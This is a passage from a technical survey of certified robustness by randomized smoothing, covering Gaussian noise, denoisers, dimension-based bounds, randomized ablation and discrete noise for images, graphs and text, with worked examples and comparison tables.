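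Hedayatnia and colleagues report certified accuracies up to a radius of 3.0, the same maximum as Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet they certify 40% of images at a radius of 2.0, 38% at 2.5 and 29% at 3.0. These radii cover one, two and three colour pixels. Better base classifiers have roughly doubled the Gaussian figures from the comparison by Jia and colleagues. The new figures come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Four pixels need a radius of 3.46, but with the 10,000 samples per image that Hedayatnia and colleagues drew, no radius above about 3.2 can be certified at σ = 1.0, however accurate the classifier.

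On CIFAR-10, the same method certifies 46.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, with a standard accuracy of 75.2%. The certified share is more than twice the 22% that the 2019 networks certified, but the radius is still too small to cover every possible change to one colour pixel.

Denoisers help less as the noise grows because they have to guess what the noise has destroyed. Shpilevskiy and colleagues describe how a denoiser can turn a blurry dog into a sharp picture of a cat. Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed it with a diffusion model and found that the distance between the results and the originals grew steadily with σ. The classifier then receives images unlike those it learned from. To address this, the same researchers search for noise that makes the denoiser's errors as misleading as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet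 at a radius of 3.0, this gave a certified accuracy of 29%, compared with 22% for training on ordinary denoised images. This training makes the classifier more tolerant of bad reconstructions but can't restore lost information.

### Turning up the noise on an existing classifier

A user who wants to certify more pixels can't just raise σ on a finished classifier, because the base classifier has to be trained to handle the stronger noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with and without such training at σ = 0.5. The share of images with a correct answer and a proven majority was 63.4% with noise training and 8.4% without it on CIFAR-10, and 56.5% and 0.4% on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues found that training with either more or less noise than is used for certification lowers certified accuracy, and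 that too little seems to be worse than too much.

A high σ also makes small budgets harder to certify. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, enough for most changes to a single grey value, the σ = 0.5 classifier of Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images. Their σ = 1.0 classifier, which can certify larger radii, certified 33%.

Moving the noise inside the network doesn't remove the growth either. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) add the noise after a transformer's first layer, which turns each small square of the image into a list of numbers. They constrain this layer so that it can't increase the length of a change to the image. The noise must still be proportional to the attack's length L, and with their settings its standard deviation is 2.54L. They tested L up to 1. Fully changing one colour pixel gives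 a length of 1.73, which would need a standard deviation of about 4.4. They acknowledge that their certificate is also looser than the one for noise added directly to the image.

### Calculating the votes instead of sampling them

Lin and colleagues report much higher figures with a method they call Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it certifies 75.2% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 46.6% for the denoiser of Hedayatnia and colleagues. It takes 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary sampling, and the base classifier needs no training on noisy images. If these certificates were valid, Gaussian noise would reduce accuracy much less than the other studies suggest.

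The method replaces the network's predictions on noisy copies with an approximation. It treats most of the network as a linear function near the image, which makes the class scores approximately Gaussian. It then replaces the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It draws samples from this distribution, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, computes a lower confidence bound on that frequency, and uses the bound in the usual formula for R. The method is fast because drawing these samples doesn't require running the network again.

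The result is only an estimate, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a formal guarantee. The confidence bound accounts for random variation in samples from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's actual outputs on noisy images. The paper bounds one part of this difference, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, but that bound contains an unspecified constant, assumes a small variance and is not used in the certificate. The paper gives no bound on the error of the linear approximation, which tends to grow with σ.

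The paper's own results show that the error can be large. For the CIFAR-10 network without noise training, direct sampling proves a majority for the correct answer on 8.4% of images, while the approximation finds one on 85.4%. So on at least 77% of the images, the method certifies a majority that 100,000 real noisy copies don't confirm. That many samples would fail to confirm a true majority only if it were extremely thin.

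The Gaussian theorem would not apply if we instead treated the approximation itself as the classifier. The theorem requires that the same base classifier classifies noisy copies of both the original and the attacked image. But the approximation is recomputed from the network's behaviour at each image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the approximation, and the theorem does not bound that change.

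### What the theorems about image size prove

Several theorems show that smoothing certificates get worse as inputs get larger, an effect that many papers call the curse of dimensionality. The main theorems concern attackers who make small changes to many input values, so they don't explain the poor results against sparse attacks.

The theorems use ℓm limits. An ℓm limit bounds the overall size of an attack, computed by raising the size of each change to the power m, adding the results and taking the m-th root. (Papers usually write ℓp, but p is the top-class probability here.) Setting m = 2 gives the Euclidean limit. As m grows, the largest change increasingly dominates, and m = ∞ gives the ℓ∞ limit. As m approaches 0, the sum of the powers approaches the number of changed values, which is the quantity limited in a sparse attack.

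Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any noise that is independent across values, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ for each. Let D be the number of values in the input, and suppose that all votes not for the winner go to one other class. The largest ℓm radius that p alone can certify is then at most

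σ / (√(2(1 − p)) · D^(1/2 − 1/m))

The proof uses the bad base classifier from the earlier five-pixel example, but the classifier now sums all D noisy values. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√D, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who shifts every value by t moves the sum by tD. A shift of order σ/√D per value is therefore enough to change the answer, and this shift gets smaller as the image gets larger.

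For m above 2, the bound shrinks as D grows. At m = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound doesn't depend on D, which agrees with the Gaussian formula for R. Below 2 the exponent is negative, so the bound loosens as D grows, and Kumar and colleagues consider it too weak to be informative there. The attack in the proof also changes all D values, which a sparse attacker can't do. So the theorem doesn't usefully limit sparse certificates.

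The theorem helps explain why certifying pixel changes with Gaussian smoothing takes so much noise, since a Gaussian pixel certificate also gives ℓ∞ protection. For CIFAR-10 at p = 0.99, the theorem implies that any noise of this kind needs a σ of at least about 0.25 to certify 8/255, while Gaussian noise needs about 0.75. Changing the shape of the noise could therefore reduce σ by at most a factor of about three, unless the classifier gives up the ℓ∞ protection. For generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues prove that the Gaussian is already the best choice for m of 2 or more, up to a constant factor. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise also made almost no difference to the base classifier's accuracy at a fixed σ.

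One of their results does use a sparse attack. If the noise is uniform over all changes whose absolute values add up to at most b, changing a single value by 2b/D can be enough to alter the answer, whatever m is. Certifying one full-range change on CIFAR-10 therefore requires b to exceed 1,536. Because b is a total over 3,072 values, the noise in each value then averages only about 0.5 in absolute value. This per-value requirement does not grow with the size of the image.

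A similar point applies to a bound for Euclidean attacks that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work. The bound has the form 5/√D times the radius of a ball that holds a share of about p of the noise. With a fixed σ, this is about 5σ for images of any size, because Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√D and the square roots cancel. The paper plots a falling curve because it sets σ to 1/√D, which makes the noise weaker as the image grows.

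Xia and colleagues split the image into two interleaved half-size images, smooth each one separately and add up the votes. If both halves reach the same p, the certified radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), which doubles the number of certified pixels at a given σ. But each base classifier receives only half the pixels. Smoothing the whole image with √2 times the noise and then averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels also gives a half-size image with noise σ and the same radius. In principle, the split therefore offers little advantage over adding more noise and averaging, though Xia and colleagues report substantial gains in practice.

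*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also finds a penalty for m above 2. Xia and colleagues credit this paper and Kumar and colleagues with first noting the effect of dimension. The paper also derives the best shape of noise against a given attacker, a shape known from the physics of crystals, but the theorem covers only images on which p is barely above one half. Certifying several fully changed pixels with Gaussian noise requires p close to 1, where the theorem does not apply and the paper relies on experiments.

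Larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this by converting a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and twice as tall. The new base classifier averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four values halves the noise, so the new classifier gives the same answers with twice the σ and certifies twice the radius R. Since k grows with the square of R, it certifies robustness to changes in four times as many pixels.

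The image also has four times as many pixels, so the certified share k/d stays the same, and so does the implied shift √(k/d). With blocks of 7 × 7, a classifier that certifies one pixel at 32 × 32 with σ = 0.75 becomes one that certifies 49 pixels at 224 × 224 with σ = 5.25. That σ is nearly the noise level the first table gives for 50 pixels. The classifier still uses no more detail than a CIFAR-10 image contains.

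## Randomized ablation: hiding most of the pixels

Gaussian noise changes every pixel of an image, whereas Levine and Feizi randomize images by ablation, which leaves a few randomly chosen pixels unchanged and removes the rest. An attacker who changes only a few pixels therefore usually changes none that the base classifier sees, and the certificate is calculated from how often this happens.

### The method step by step

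Randomized ablation keeps a uniformly random set of e of the image's d pixels and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing". The base classifier classifies many such masked copies, and the method takes a majority vote over the results, as in any smoothing method.

With e = 2, the five-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0, 0.7) has ten possible masked copies, one of which is (–, 0.9, –, 0.0, –). For MNIST digits, Levine and Feizi settled on 45 visible pixels out of 784. For ImageNet photographs, they got their best median with 1,000 out of 50,176, about 2% of the image. They train the base classifier on masked images with the same e as in the vote.

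A neural network needs a number at every position, so a missing pixel needs a numerical code. Levine and Feizi turn each grey value s into the pair (s, 1 − s). White becomes (1, 0), black becomes (0, 1) and mid-grey becomes (0.5, 0.5). A missing pixel is (0, 0), which no brightness can produce because the two numbers of a real pixel always add up to 1. The same encoding gives colour images six channels instead of three.

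The proof would hold for any code, even if missing pixels were black. But a visible black pixel in an MNIST digit is evidence that no pen stroke passes through that point, and the classifier would lose this evidence without a separate code for missing pixels. The code can be simple. When Levine and Feizi filled the gaps with the average pixel value of the training set, standard accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median certified budget fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. The average is a dark grey that few MNIST pixels have, so the network could still identify the missing pixels.

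Filling the gaps with random values, as in the discrete noise of Lee and colleagues, loses much more information because the classifier can't tell which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi compare the two methods on ImageNet-sized inputs, with each set so that p = 0.596 is just enough to certify one channel value. A masked copy then carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for a copy with random replacements. The calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is not true of photographs.

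### Why the votes cannot move far

Suppose the attacker turns image x into x′ by changing k pixels, and we mask both images at the same positions. The classifier's votes on the two masked copies can differ only if at least one changed pixel is visible, because otherwise the copies are identical.

Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things out of n. There are C(d, e) possible draws, and C(d − k, e) of them avoid all k changed pixels. The probability that a draw reveals at least one changed pixel is therefore

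Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e)

The overlap argument from the smoothing recipe then applies, so no class's probability can change by more than Δ. The answer is certified at k if p − Δ is above one half. Δ is smaller when an attacker changes fewer than k pixels, so the bound covers those attacks too.

In the five-pixel image with e = 2, each pixel is visible in four of the ten masked copies. An attacker who changes one pixel can alter at most four votes, so Δ = 0.4. If all ten copies get the winning answer, at least six still do after the attack, and the answer is certified at k = 1. If only nine do, as few as five may remain after the attack, which is not a majority. Two changed pixels affect seven of the ten copies, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified at k = 2.

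This proof does not depend on the new values of the changed pixels, so unlike the Gaussian conversion, it needs no limit on them. The certificate also counts a colour pixel once, whether the attacker changes one of its channels or all three.

### The most that a perfect classifier could certify

Even a base classifier that is right on every masked copy has a limited certificate. With p = 1, the condition p − Δ > 1/2 requires all k changed pixels to be hidden in more than half of the draws. Each changed pixel is hidden with probability 1 − e/d, and the draws are close to independent across pixels, so this probability is roughly (1 − e/d)^k, or about exp(−ke/d). It stays above one half as long as

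k < ln 2 · d/e ≈ 0.69 · d/e

For MNIST with e = 45, the approximation gives about 12, which is slightly too high. The exact formula gives a probability of 0.520 at k = 11 and 0.489 at k = 12, so the limit is 11 pixels. For ImageNet with e = 1,000, the approximation gives 34.8 and the exact limit is 34.

The table compares the exact limits with the medians that Levine and Feizi measured. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 medians cover all test images, and the ImageNet medians cover only the correctly classified ones. The last column gives the p that an image needs to reach the median.

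| Dataset | Visible pixels e | Limit on k | Measured median | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 11 | 8 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 9 | 7 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 69 | 63 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 34 | 33 | 0.985 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 17 | 16 | 0.978 |

At e = 1,000, half of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs have certificates within one pixel of the 34-pixel limit imposed by the ablation mechanism, so a better network could add at most one pixel to each. The median certificate over all ImageNet images is 16 pixels, because 39% of the images have no correct prediction to certify. A better network could raise this median, but not above 34 unless it also worked with fewer visible pixels.

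On MNIST the base classifier still matters, because reaching the limit of 11 requires p above 0.980 and the median digit falls well short of that. On CIFAR-10 the network overfits. With 75 visible pixels, it correctly classified 99.3% of masked training copies but only 74.1% of masked test copies. This surprised Levine and Feizi, since the network hardly ever sees the same masked copy twice.

The limit also determines how much of an image can stay visible for a given k. With a perfect classifier, the largest visible share is about 1 − 2^(−1/k), or roughly 0.69/k. The table also gives the share for a more realistic p of 0.9, with the number of visible pixels it allows.

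| k | Visible share, p = 1 | Visible share, p = 0.9 | CIFAR-10 pixels, p = 0.9 | ImageNet pixels, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 409 | 20,070 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 99 | 4,872 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 31 | 1,576 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 10 | 509 |

The share of pixels kept hardly depends on image size, so large images keep more pixels and are easier to certify. At k = 16, a CIFAR-10 image keeps 31 pixels, while an ImageNet photograph keeps 1,576, more than an entire CIFAR-10 image contains.

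Gaussian noise needs σ = 5.41 for the same k and p. If all images are equally likely, as assumed earlier, a noisy ImageNet copy then carries at most about 310 bits about the original, and a masked copy carries about 37,800. The assumption exaggerates the gap. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so averaging them recovers more from the noisy copy, and the visible pixels of the masked copy partly repeat one another.

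### Why more samples add little

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 visible pixels out of 784. That is too many to check, so the method estimates p from a random sample, as Gaussian smoothing does. The sampling ceiling hardly matters here, because with 10,000 copies and α = 5%, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p of 0.9997, which is enough to reach the limit on k in every row of the first table.

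Certifying 34 pixels on ImageNet requires p above 0.9958. At the stricter α of 0.1%, about 1,600 unanimous copies are enough to establish this, whereas Gaussian noise at σ = 1 needs about 320 million copies to certify ten colour pixels. Ablation needs fewer because its bound subtracts a fixed Δ from p, so moving p even closer to 1 barely changes the bound. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, and the medians did not change.

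### Keeping the correct class among the top m answers

Some systems return several answers, such as the five most likely labels for a photograph. For these systems, Jia and colleagues extend ablation to the weaker guarantee that the correct class stays among the m most frequent answers.

To push the correct class out of the top three, an attacker has to lift three rivals above it. Each masked copy votes for only one class, so all rivals together can gain at most Δ, which the attacker has to divide among them. Bounding each rival separately, as if each could gain Δ, is therefore too pessimistic.

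Take the m strongest rivals and let S_t be the combined probability of the weakest t among them. After the attack, these t rivals have at most S_t + Δ between them, so at least one of them has no more than the average, (S_t + Δ)/t. The correct class, with probability p_c, therefore stays in the top m if

p_c − Δ > (S_t + Δ)/t for at least one t from 1 to m

Suppose the correct class has 40% of the votes on an ImageNet photograph and its three strongest rivals have 20%, 15% and 10%. Keeping first place requires 0.40 − Δ > 0.20 + Δ, so Δ must be below 0.10, which allows five changed pixels at e = 1,000. For a place in the top three, t = 1 allows Δ up to 0.15, or eight pixels, and t = 3 allows Δ up to 0.1875, or ten pixels. The bound is larger at t = 3 only because it splits the votes an attacker can change among all three rivals.

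With a perfect base classifier, the condition becomes Δ < m/(m + 1), and the limit on k rises to about ln(m + 1) · d/e. For m = 3, this is twice the limit for a single answer, or 68 pixels on ImageNet at e = 1,000. In Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the guarantee against five changed pixels covered 78.0% of images for the top three answers and 63.6% for the top one.

### No better proof from the same information

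Jia and colleagues also show that the certificate for the top answer is tight, meaning that no stronger guarantee follows from p and the rivals' probabilities alone. Like the Gaussian proof, theirs uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the geometry is simpler. Masked copies fall into three groups: those that only the original image can produce, those that only the attacked image can produce, and those that both can produce. Each image produces all of its possible copies with equal probability.

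The worst base classifier gives the winning answer on as many as possible of the copies that only the original image can produce. These copies have a total probability of Δ, and the attack eliminates them. The classifier gives the strongest rival's answer on all the copies that only the attacked image can produce. The winner's probability falls to exactly p − Δ, and the rival's rises by Δ. In the five-pixel image, a classifier does this if it answers "cat" whenever the third pixel is visible with its original value of 0.5 and "dog" whenever that pixel is visible with any other value.

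For Gaussian noise, subtracting a fixed Δ gave a looser bound than necessary, because the noisy copies of the two images overlap everywhere to varying degrees. Masked copies overlap completely or not at all, so subtracting Δ already gives the best possible bound. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a framework that includes ablation as a special case, notes that ablation doesn't evaluate the base classifier on the entire input space. The votes on the original image therefore don't show how the classifier reacts to an attacked pixel, and the proof has to assume the worst case. For m above 1, the certificate of Jia and colleagues is within one pixel of the best possible.

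Jia and colleagues' theorem is also slightly sharper than the original. Every true probability is a multiple of 1/C(d, e), so they round the lower bound on the winner's probability up to the next multiple and the upper bounds on the rivals' probabilities down. In the five-pixel image with e = 2, the multiples are of 1/10, so a lower bound of 0.83 becomes 0.9. With 4 × 10⁷³ possible draws, rounding changes the bounds far too little to matter, and they call the difference negligible on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

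Better confidence intervals help more. Levine and Feizi's simple test cannot certify an image whose correct class gets less than half the votes, even if the other votes are spread over hundreds of classes. Jia and colleagues instead bound each class's probability separately, dividing the error rate α by the number of classes.

Suppose the winner gets 48% of 100,000 votes on an ImageNet photograph and the runner-up gets 12%. The simple rule certifies nothing. Even when α = 0.1% is divided among 1,000 classes, the separate bounds are about 47.2% and 12.5%. The gap between them allows Δ up to about 0.17, which covers nine pixels at e = 1,000. So the error from having many classes, which Levine and Feizi had warned about, is small at this number of samples.

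Separate bounds raise certified accuracy at one pixel from 70.4% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on ImageNet. At five pixels, the gains are 2.6 and 2.2 points. The gains shrink as k grows because the additional images they certify, whose top class is not proven to have a majority, tend to be certified only for small k.

### Attacking the MNIST classifier

A tight proof describes the worst base classifier with a given p, and a trained network may be far from the worst. Levine and Feizi tested this by attacking their MNIST classifier with e = 45. They used the Pointwise attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). The attack needs only the classifier's answers and tries to change as few pixels as possible. For each image, they used ten random restarts and kept the best result. Every query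 required 10,000 masked copies, so they attacked only 275 images. The figures for the other models come from Schott and colleagues.

| MNIST model | Standard accuracy (%) | Median pixels needed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 10 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 98.8 | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues | 99.0 | 16.5 |
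| Schott and colleagues, pixels rounded | 99.0 | 22 |
| Randomized ablation | 96.7 | 31 |

Ablation withstood the largest attacks, but its standard accuracy was 2.3 points lower than that of the next best model. To succeed, the attack had to change nearly four times as many pixels as the median certified budget.

The formula for Δ helps explain the gap. When 31 of 784 pixels have changed, only 15% of the masked copies include none of them, and an average copy includes 1.8. If every copy with a changed pixel were misclassified, the classifier would have lost its majority long before 31 changes. The network evidently classifies many copies with one or two changed pixels correctly, but the proof assumes that the attack could make all of them wrong.

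Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attack, so forcing a wrong answer would take more pixels. A stronger attack might need fewer, although an attack that only queries the model is not necessarily weak. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a random search that used no gradients broke more images than gradient attacks did on CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks. The choice of attack still matters a great deal. On the other defended CIFAR-10 models in that paper, two earlier gradient attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the strongest combination did. The paper did not test an ablation classifier, so it gives no newer figure to compare with the 31 pixels.

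### Transformers and masked pretraining

The networks in these experiments are convolutional, so they slide small filters over the whole image, including its gaps. Vision transformers seem better suited to masked images because they represent each small square of the image by a token and can leave tokens out. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses this to defend against stickers and other compact patches. Each masked copy shows one vertical strip of the image, and the transformer drops every token that is completely hidden, so missing tokens need no numerical code. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes how language models can do the same by blocking all attention to a hidden word.

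Many current systems start from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. *ViP* reports that using this pretraining in its patch defence raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 2%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares a masked autoencoder, an ordinary vision transformer and a convolutional network as base models, and calls the masked autoencoder the state of the art. *MRCert* (2026) also builds its patch defence on masking. All of these defences rely on the attacked pixels forming a block.

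The transformer loses much of its advantage when the visible pixels are scattered. A common design cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each square into a token. With 1,000 visible pixels spread at random, a square contains about five of them on average, and only 0.6% of squares contain none. The transformer can therefore drop only about one of the 196 tokens, and nearly all the pixels in the others are hidden.

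Hiding whole squares would avoid this, and the same proof applies with squares in place of pixels. An attacker who changes 16 scattered pixels can alter up to 16 squares, so for the guarantee to hold, even a perfect classifier can see at most seven of the 196. Those seven contain 1,792 pixels, compared with about 2,100 when single pixels are hidden. The transformer would get a few sharp fragments instead of a sparse view of the whole scene, and would need a fraction of the computation. Experiments would have to show whether it classifies the fragments more accurately.

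Pretraining on masked images does not by itself prepare a network for so little input. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) found that a masked autoencoder's internal description of an image stays nearly the same across 100 random maskings, which should help keep the vote stable. But in *Growing to See* (2026), a self-supervised transformer kept only about 52% of its accuracy when half of the input was hidden, and about 75% with a better training schedule. The final classification layer in that test had not been adapted to masked images. Levine and Feizi's convolutional network, which was trained on masked images and classified each image by a vote over 10,000 masked copies, kept 80% of its ordinary accuracy with 98% of the pixels hidden. Training at the right level of masking may therefore matter more than architecture.

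*EnsembleSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining such votes, still describes classifying random subsets of the input as the basis of state-of-the-art certified defences. The approach also works for inputs that combine several kinds of data. *MMCert* (2024) draws a separate number of visible elements from each kind, such as video frames and sound samples. In all of its comparisons, it certified more than ablation with a single draw across all kinds.

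Ablation works poorly when the answer depends on a few particular elements. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the MMCert approach on memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but offensive together. They randomly hid half of the words and image squares in about 100 memes that a safety model had flagged correctly. On average, the model flagged only 12% of the masked copies, and no meme could be certified. If an answer needs two specific elements and each is visible half the time, both are visible in only a quarter of the copies.

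Delattre and colleagues attribute the failure to hiding. They report that their own method, which replaces words at random and adds Gaussian noise to the picture, certifies some of these memes. But their method randomizes only words that an attacker might append to the caption. When they randomized half of the whole caption, its accuracy fell to 3.8%. The memes themselves are also part of the difficulty, because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse the correct answer, and no valid certificate can cover a one-word change that does this.

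## Noise for discrete values: pixels, graph edges and words

The discrete noise of Lee and colleagues keeps each input value with a fixed probability κ and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, all equally likely. Unlike ablation, it doesn't mark which values it has changed, so a noisy copy looks like an ordinary input with many errors. This noise suits any data whose values come from a finite set, such as the 256 brightness levels of an image, the links in a network or the words of a vocabulary.

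### A tight certificate worked by hand

If κ = 0.8, each pixel of a black-and-white image flips with probability 0.2. When an attacker turns one black pixel white, all other pixels have the same distribution in noisy copies of the original and attacked images, so only the changed pixel gives evidence about which image a noisy copy came from. That pixel is black in 80% of noisy copies of the original and 20% of noisy copies of the attacked image.

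Suppose p = 0.9. The worst base classifier with this p gives the winning answer first on the copies most typical of the original, those with a black pixel. These account for 0.8 of the 0.9, but their probability after the attack is only 0.2. The remaining 0.1 comes from copies with a white pixel, which are four times as likely after the attack, so the 0.1 becomes 0.4. The winner keeps at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the votes, which is more than half, so the prediction is certified for k = 1. Any p above 0.875 is enough for this certificate.

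With two changed pixels, the copies fall into three groups, according to how many of the two pixels still match the original.

| Matching pixels | Probability, original image | Probability, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

When p is 0.9, it covers all of the first row and 0.26 of the second, so the winner has only 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30 after the attack. A certificate for k = 2 requires p above 0.969.

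Lee and colleagues call these groups likelihood-ratio regions, because all copies in a group have the same ratio between their two probabilities. Filling the groups in order of that ratio gives the worst case, again by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so no stronger certificate can be proved from p alone. The simple overlap bound would certify nothing here. At k = 1 the two images' noise distributions overlap by only 40%, so Δ is 0.6 and even p = 1 guarantees a probability of only 0.4, which is less than a majority.

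The required p rises unevenly, to 0.9922 at k = 3 and 0.9928 at k = 4. Certified accuracy on black-and-white MNIST digits fell unevenly too, from 92.1% at one pixel to 77.4% at two, 53.9% at three, 52.4% at four and 35.7% at five. The two-pixel figure lies between the Gaussian formula's 55.7% for the same network and the true figure of 92.6%. The discrete certificate does better than the Gaussian one because it accounts for the rounding step. Adding Gaussian noise and rounding each pixel back to black or white is the same as flipping pixels at random.

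Lee and colleagues formed their groups by counting changes over the whole image, which took about four days of computing on ImageNet for each choice of κ and k. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, showed that the unchanged positions cancel out, as in the example above, so only k + 1 groups remain for black-and-white data and 2k + 1 for data with more levels. Their method produced the same ImageNet certificates in 2.5 milliseconds.

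### What unmarked replacements cost

Random replacement certifies less than ablation in practice, but its formula is not the cause. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) proved that, for the same p and κ, random replacement certifies at least as large a k as masking each value independently, provided κ is at least one divided by the number of possible values. The advantage shrinks towards zero as that number grows. With 256 possible values and κ = 0.1, certifying against one changed value requires p above 0.596 under replacement and above 0.6 under masking.

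In this sense, Bojchevski and colleagues are right that ablation gives looser guarantees. Jia and colleagues prove that the ablation certificate is tight, but their proof covers only ablation's own noise, so the two claims are compatible.

The loss comes through p, because the base classifier can't distinguish real values from replaced ones. In Levine and Feizi's comparison at ImageNet scale, replacement keeps slightly more real values than ablation (15,053 on average against 14,521) but leaves less than half as much information (about 50,590 bits against 116,168). Those 15,053 values would carry about 120,000 bits if the classifier could identify them, so about 70,000 bits are lost because it can't.

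This calculation assumes that all images are equally likely. Under the same assumption, replacement preserves more information than ablation for black-and-white images. With κ = 0.8, a noisy copy of a 784-pixel image carries about 218 bits, whereas ablation that certifies four pixels at the same p can show only 122 pixels, or 122 bits. But the median certified budget on MNIST is higher for ablation, at 8 pixels compared with 4 for replacement, although Levine and Feizi tested ablation on grey digits and Lee and colleagues tested replacement on black-and-white ones. Bit counts are therefore only a rough guide to how well a network will classify the copies. On ImageNet, the calculation and the experiments both favour ablation, with a median of 16 whole pixels compared with one colour channel for replacement.

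### Graphs: separate noise for adding and deleting edges

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A computer can store it as a table with an entry for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. Nearly all the entries are 0, so flipping 0s and 1s with equal probability is destructive. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes in their calculation. Flipping each entry with a probability of just 1% adds about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, while the average node has 6 real ones. Even this much noise gives only a weak certificate, since certifying against one changed entry requires p above 0.995.

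Sparsity-aware smoothing deletes existing edges with one probability and adds new ones with another, much smaller probability. The attacker also has separate limits on deletions and additions. The certificate again sorts the noisy copies into likelihood-ratio regions, but the required p depends on the kind of change. The following values are for noise that deletes 60% of the edges and adds 1% of the missing ones.

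| Attacker's change | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 0.697 |
| 2 deletions | 0.816 |
| 1 addition | 0.825 |
| 2 additions | 0.986 |

Deletions are easier to certify than additions because an edge that the attacker deletes would have been missing from 60% of the noisy copies anyway. The noise rarely adds edges, so an edge that the attacker adds appears in 40% of the copies when it would otherwise appear in very few.

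The same noise works for other sparse data. Each node in Cora-ML also has a list of binary features. Bojchevski and colleagues certified a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, against changes to these lists. The table gives the largest certified budget for each kind of change on its own, averaged over nodes.

| Noise on the feature lists | Deletions | Additions |
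|---|---|---|
| Flips 10% of all entries | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Deletes 60%, adds 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Deletes 80%, adds 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Deletes 80%, adds none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

For the first two rows, Bojchevski and colleagues chose the strongest noise that still left reasonable accuracy. Separate probabilities improve both budgets in the third and fourth rows. An ordinary sparse budget k allows any mix of additions and deletions, so it requires a certificate for every way of dividing k between them. The weaker protection against additions therefore limits the k that can be certified, and most of the gain in deletions is lost.

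Edges are harder to certify than features. In a test that allowed changes to both, the noise deleted 40% of the edges and added missing ones with a probability of 0.00002. An edge added by the attacker survives in 60% of the copies, but the noise alone almost never creates it. Certifying a single added edge therefore requires p above 0.99998. A node with six neighbours may also actually change class when it gains a few misleading ones. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three graph networks they tested is very robust to changes in structure.

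Noise that only deletes edges is useful when someone may have added false edges before the classifier sees the graph. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, so a certificate against enough deletions proves that the classifier would have given the clean graph the same answer.

### Words and tokens

The ablation bound applies to text almost unchanged. In the formula for Δ, d is now the number of words, e the number left visible and k the number the attacker may replace. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier work that replaces words with a mask symbol in this way, and notes that running a large language model on so many copies takes a lot of computation.

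Short texts leave the classifier few words to classify from. If the attacker may replace one word of a 20-word review, even a perfect classifier can be certified only if it sees at most nine of the words. If the attacker may replace two, the limit is five.

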